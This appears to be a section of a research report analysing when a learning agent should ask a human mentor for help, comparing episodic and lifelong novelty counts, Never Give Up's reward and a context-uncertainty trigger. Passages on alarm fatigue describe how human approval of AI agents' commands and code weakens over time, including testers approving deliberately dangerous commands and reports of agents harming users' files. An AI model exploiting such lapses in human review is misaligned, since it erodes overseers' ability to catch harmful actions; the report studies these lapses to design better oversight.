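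## How many needless or missed requests for help does each count cause?

With exact counts, an episodic trigger fires whenever a lifelong trigger would. This general rule explains why an agent with an episodic trigger repeatedly asks about the same starting square. The proof, request totals and worked examples below are original to this report.

### Why the episodic trigger fires at least as often

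Suppose an agent asks for help whenever its count of earlier visits to a state is below a threshold m. If the counts are exact, the episodic count n never exceeds the lifelong count N, because N includes visits from all episodes. The episodic count therefore triggers every request that the lifelong count does, and it can trigger extra ones. At the familiar doorway in episode 1,001, for example, n is 0 and N is 1,000, so only the episodic count triggers a request if m is at most 1,000.

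Combining the two triggers therefore achieves nothing if they share a threshold. Asking for help when either one fires is the same as using the episodic trigger alone, and asking when both fire is the same as using the lifelong trigger alone.

The proof compares the triggers at the same moment in the same history, with exact counts of the same features. In practice, an episodic trigger can miss requests that a lifelong one would make, for several reasons:

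- **Approximate counts.** E3B can rate a new place as familiar even though the RND error there is still high.
- **Different features.** Suppose n counts visits to a position, while N also takes into account whether the stove there is on fire. If the agent has passed the stove five times this episode and now finds it burning for the first time ever, n is 5 and N is 0.
- **Slow lifelong estimators.** After 20 steps in a new room, an episodic memory may rate the room as familiar while the RND error has hardly moved.
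- **Frozen counters.** If N stops when training ends but n keeps running, n can exceed N.
- **A fixed budget of requests.** An agent that spends its budget on familiar places has nothing left when it reaches an unfamiliar one.

When an agent asks for help and a mentor takes over, the agent may also reach states it would not have reached alone, so two agents with different triggers for asking soon have different histories.

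### Counting the requests

Suppose an agent crosses 50 cells once per episode for 1,000 episodes, and asks for help in a cell if its count of earlier visits there is below 3. With the lifelong count, it asks 150 times, all in the first three episodes. With the episodic count, every cell has a count of 0 when the agent arrives, so it asks 50 times per episode and 50,000 times in total. It makes 49,850 of these requests in cells it has already crossed at least three times.

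Changing the threshold doesn't help the episodic trigger. A threshold of 1 still produces 50,000 requests, and a threshold of 0 produces none. With a budget of 5,000 requests, the episodic agent uses up its requests in 100 episodes. If it meets a new cupboard in episode 1,001, it can't ask about it, while the lifelong agent still has 4,850 requests left.

Whether the extra requests are needless depends on whether the map changes. The next table gives the totals for three kinds of environment, all with 50 cells per map and a threshold of 3.

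| Maps | Episodic count | Lifelong count of positions | Lifelong count of positions and maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50,000 | 150 | 150 |
| 20, chosen at random | 50,000 | 150 | 3,000 |
| A new one every episode | 50,000 | 150 | 50,000 |

On a single map, the episodic trigger causes 49,850 needless requests. If every map is new, the lifelong count of positions omits the same number of requests. The agent may have needed some of these, but probably not all, because an agent that knows what walls and doors do can cross most cells of a new maze without help.

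### How people respond to needless requests

Extra requests take up the mentor's time and may also make the mentor less careful. Hospitals have a similar problem with the monitors that track patients' breathing and heart rate. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, cite studies in which over 90% of alarms in children's intensive care, and over 70% in adult intensive care, were irrelevant to the patient's safety. In psychology experiments, people who hear many false alarms quickly learn to ignore them or respond more slowly. However, Bonafide and colleagues noted that there was little hospital data to support this "alarm fatigue".

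In a later video study in a children's hospital (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*), less than 1% of alarms required action, and nurses took over ten minutes on average to respond. These figures don't show that false alarms caused the delay, since the nurses may have been busy with other patients.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms to designers setting alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Frequent false alarms can reduce people's trust and make them less likely to respond. A designer who chooses the episodic trigger because it misses nothing would run the same risk.

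The evidence is mixed. In a driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates.

Programming agents are closer to the present case, because many ask a person to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers answered such requests and the researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it used the study to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check. The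 testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

If a mentor's attention declined in the same way, the episodic trigger could cause missed help even with an unlimited budget. Suppose each episode is one session, and the agent meets the new cupboard after crossing all 50 familiar cells. Its request about the cupboard would be the first of the session with the lifelong trigger, but the 51st with the episodic one. By Anthropic's figures, the mentor would be about a third as likely to notice the danger at the 51st request as at the first. The comparison is rough because the testers could approve a command without thinking, whereas a mentor who demonstrates an action must at least choose one.

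Reviewers can also become less thorough over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward all code. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure its quality.

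The wording of a request matters as well as its frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of its programming agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. Plans may need changing more often, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap suggests that people don't approve everything automatically. An agent that asks for help could therefore state what is unfamiliar, such as "I have never seen this lever", instead of just stopping.

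Some researchers include the effect of workload in the rule for when to ask for help. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose performance improves with practice and then declines as more tasks arrive. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that referring every action to the reviewer was less safe than referring only some. Both papers assume how fatigue develops rather than measuring it in people.

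### Never Give Up's reward as a trigger

Never Give Up's novelty reward combines an episodic and a lifelong measure, but it can be higher in a known place than in an unknown one. Using it to trigger requests for help is therefore not a reliable way to avoid choosing between the counts.

Suppose the agent first came across the cupboard during this episode and has stayed there until its ten nearest neighbours in memory are all duplicates. The episodic reward has fallen to 0.32. The lifelong factor is at most 5, so the product is at most 1.6. When the agent then walks through the familiar doorway for the first time this episode, the product is about 30, even though the lifelong factor there is at its minimum of 1. The familiar doorway therefore scores about 19 times as high as the unfamiliar cupboard.

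The doorway also scores higher than the cupboard, at about 10 or 3, with the other values that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give for the kernel's constant. With the Atari settings, the cupboard would match the doorway only if the limit on the lifelong factor rose from 5 to nearly 100.

No threshold fixes this. If the trigger fires above 1.5, it can fire at the cupboard after ten visits, but it also fires at every familiar place the agent enters for the first time in an episode. If it fires above 31, it doesn't fire at the doorway, and it can fire when the agent first sees the cupboard, because the product can then reach 153. But it stops firing at the second look, when the product drops to 5, whether or not the agent has learned anything.

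Even the higher threshold would produce false alarms, because the episodic reward also depends on how different a place is from the rest of the episode. The doorway would score about 43 if its ten nearest neighbours were at twice the usual squared distance. If the published formula is taken literally, the agent would also ask about the square where it has begun every episode, because the memory is empty at the first step and the formula gives that square a score of 1/0.001, or 1,000.

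The product of exact counts that Henaff and colleagues tested has the same problem. In episode 1,001, it gives the doorway 0.03 on the first visit but gives the cupboard zero on the second visit. This is useful for exploration, but either kind of ignorance can be a reason to ask for help, so a low episodic reading should not cancel a high lifelong one.

### Better ways to combine the readings

The simplest fix is to use only the lifelong reading. In a building that never changes, this gives the 150 requests calculated above. If the reading is an RND error, the program should compare the error itself with a threshold rather than use Never Give Up's lifelong factor, which depends on an average that changes during training. The lifelong reading still has the weaknesses described earlier. For example, it can miss what is new about the current map.

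A better design for changing environments adds a separate estimate of the agent's uncertainty about the current context, and the agent asks for help when either reading is high. The dungeon model shows how this could work, since its remaining variance includes the agent's uncertainty about both dungeons in general and the current one. Suppose the agent opens ten chests in each of 101 dungeons, and asks for help before opening a chest if that variance is above 0.3. As before, rewards within a dungeon have a variance of 1, and τ² is the variance between dungeons. The table compares this rule with two count triggers.

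| The agent asks when | Requests if all dungeons are alike (τ² = 0) | Requests if dungeons differ a lot (τ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| n is below 3 | 303 | 303 |
| N is below 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The remaining variance is above 0.3 | 4 | 304 |

Each count trigger produces the same number of requests in both worlds. The variance trigger behaves almost like the lifelong count when dungeons are alike and almost like the episodic count when they differ. It also fires at a lever, a kind of object the agent has never encountered, whichever dungeon it is in.

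A neural network can't compute this variance exactly, but the program could instead use the variances in a learned belief about the current task, like the one in Zintgraf and colleagues' VariBAD. It would still need the lifelong reading for tasks unlike those the belief network was trained on. None of the asking agents in the previous section uses this design, so it is untested.

High uncertainty about the context isn't always a reason to ask for help. An agent in a new maze doesn't know where the exit is, but it can search without help if wrong turns do no harm. The designer could let the context estimate trigger a request only before actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

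The episodic count is still useful for narrower jobs, such as avoiding repeated questions. If the mentor has already answered a question in this episode, the agent can reuse the answer, provided that nothing relevant has changed. For this, the program should count answers in the episode instead of visits, since an agent may have visited a place many times without getting help there.

Episodic counts can also help detect loops. RIDE and NovelD use them to discourage loops, whereas an agent using them to decide when to seek help would ask when n is high. If an agent has passed the doorway once in each of 1,000 episodes and now passes it for the eighth time in one episode, it is probably stuck. The lifelong count barely changes, rising only from 1,000 to 1,007. But N divided by the number of episodes gives the usual number of visits per episode, which can be compared with n. Without that comparison,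 the agent would also ask for help in places such as a central hallway, where many visits are normal.

### A test with three cases

Three situations are enough to show a trigger's main errors. The table gives the value each measure would have in the building before the program records the current visit.

| Situation | n | N for the position | N for the position and building | Never Give Up's product | Correct response |
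|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar doorway, early in episode 1,001 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 30 | Carry on |
| A cupboard that was new this episode, after ten visits without help | 10 | 10 | 10 | At most 1.6 | Ask |
| The doorway's position in a new building that looks familiar | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | About 30 | Ask |

The correct responses are based on the assumptions that the agent hasn't yet learned how to handle the cupboard and that a mistake at the new doorway would have serious consequences.

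- **The episodic count** gets the doorway and the cupboard the wrong way round. To respond correctly to both, its trigger would have to fire at 10 but not at 0.
- **The lifelong count of positions** can separate the doorway from the cupboard, but a threshold of 3 is too low, because the count reaches 3 after three visits to the cupboard, however little the agent has learned from them. A threshold of 100 works, although it raises the total in the 50-cell example from 150 requests to 5,000. No threshold works for the new building, where the position already has a count of 1,000.
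- **The lifelong count of positions and buildings** passes all three cases with a threshold of 100. In a world where every building is new, however, it also makes the agent ask in every cell.
- **Never Give Up's product** fails for the reasons given above. It gives the same reading for the doorway in both buildings, and a lower one for the cupboard.
- **A lifelong reading with a separate context estimate** can pass all three if both parts are accurate. The lifelong reading should fire at the cupboard, and the context estimate at the doorway in the new building.

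The familiar doorway and its counterpart in the new building have the same n and the same N for the position, so no rule based only on those two numbers can respond correctly to both.

Anyone with a trained agent and control over its environment can run the test:

1. Choose a state that the agent has visited in many training episodes and handles well. Start a new episode, bring the agent there within the first few steps, and record the trigger's reading.
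2. Keep one object or room out of training. Put the agent in front of it, keep it there for several dozen steps without help, and record the reading at every step.
3. Build a new map with a position that looks familiar but where the usual action is wrong. Take the agent there and record the reading.

The tester should compare the readings before choosing a threshold. If the reading in step 1 indicates as much novelty as the reading in step 2 or 3, no threshold can give the correct response in all three steps. All three are necessary because an agent that always asks for help would pass steps 2 and 3, and an agent that never asks would pass step 1.

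The tester should also check what the agent would do without help. If the agent has learned to use the new object correctly by the end of step 2, a request at that point would be needless, and the trigger should have stopped firing.
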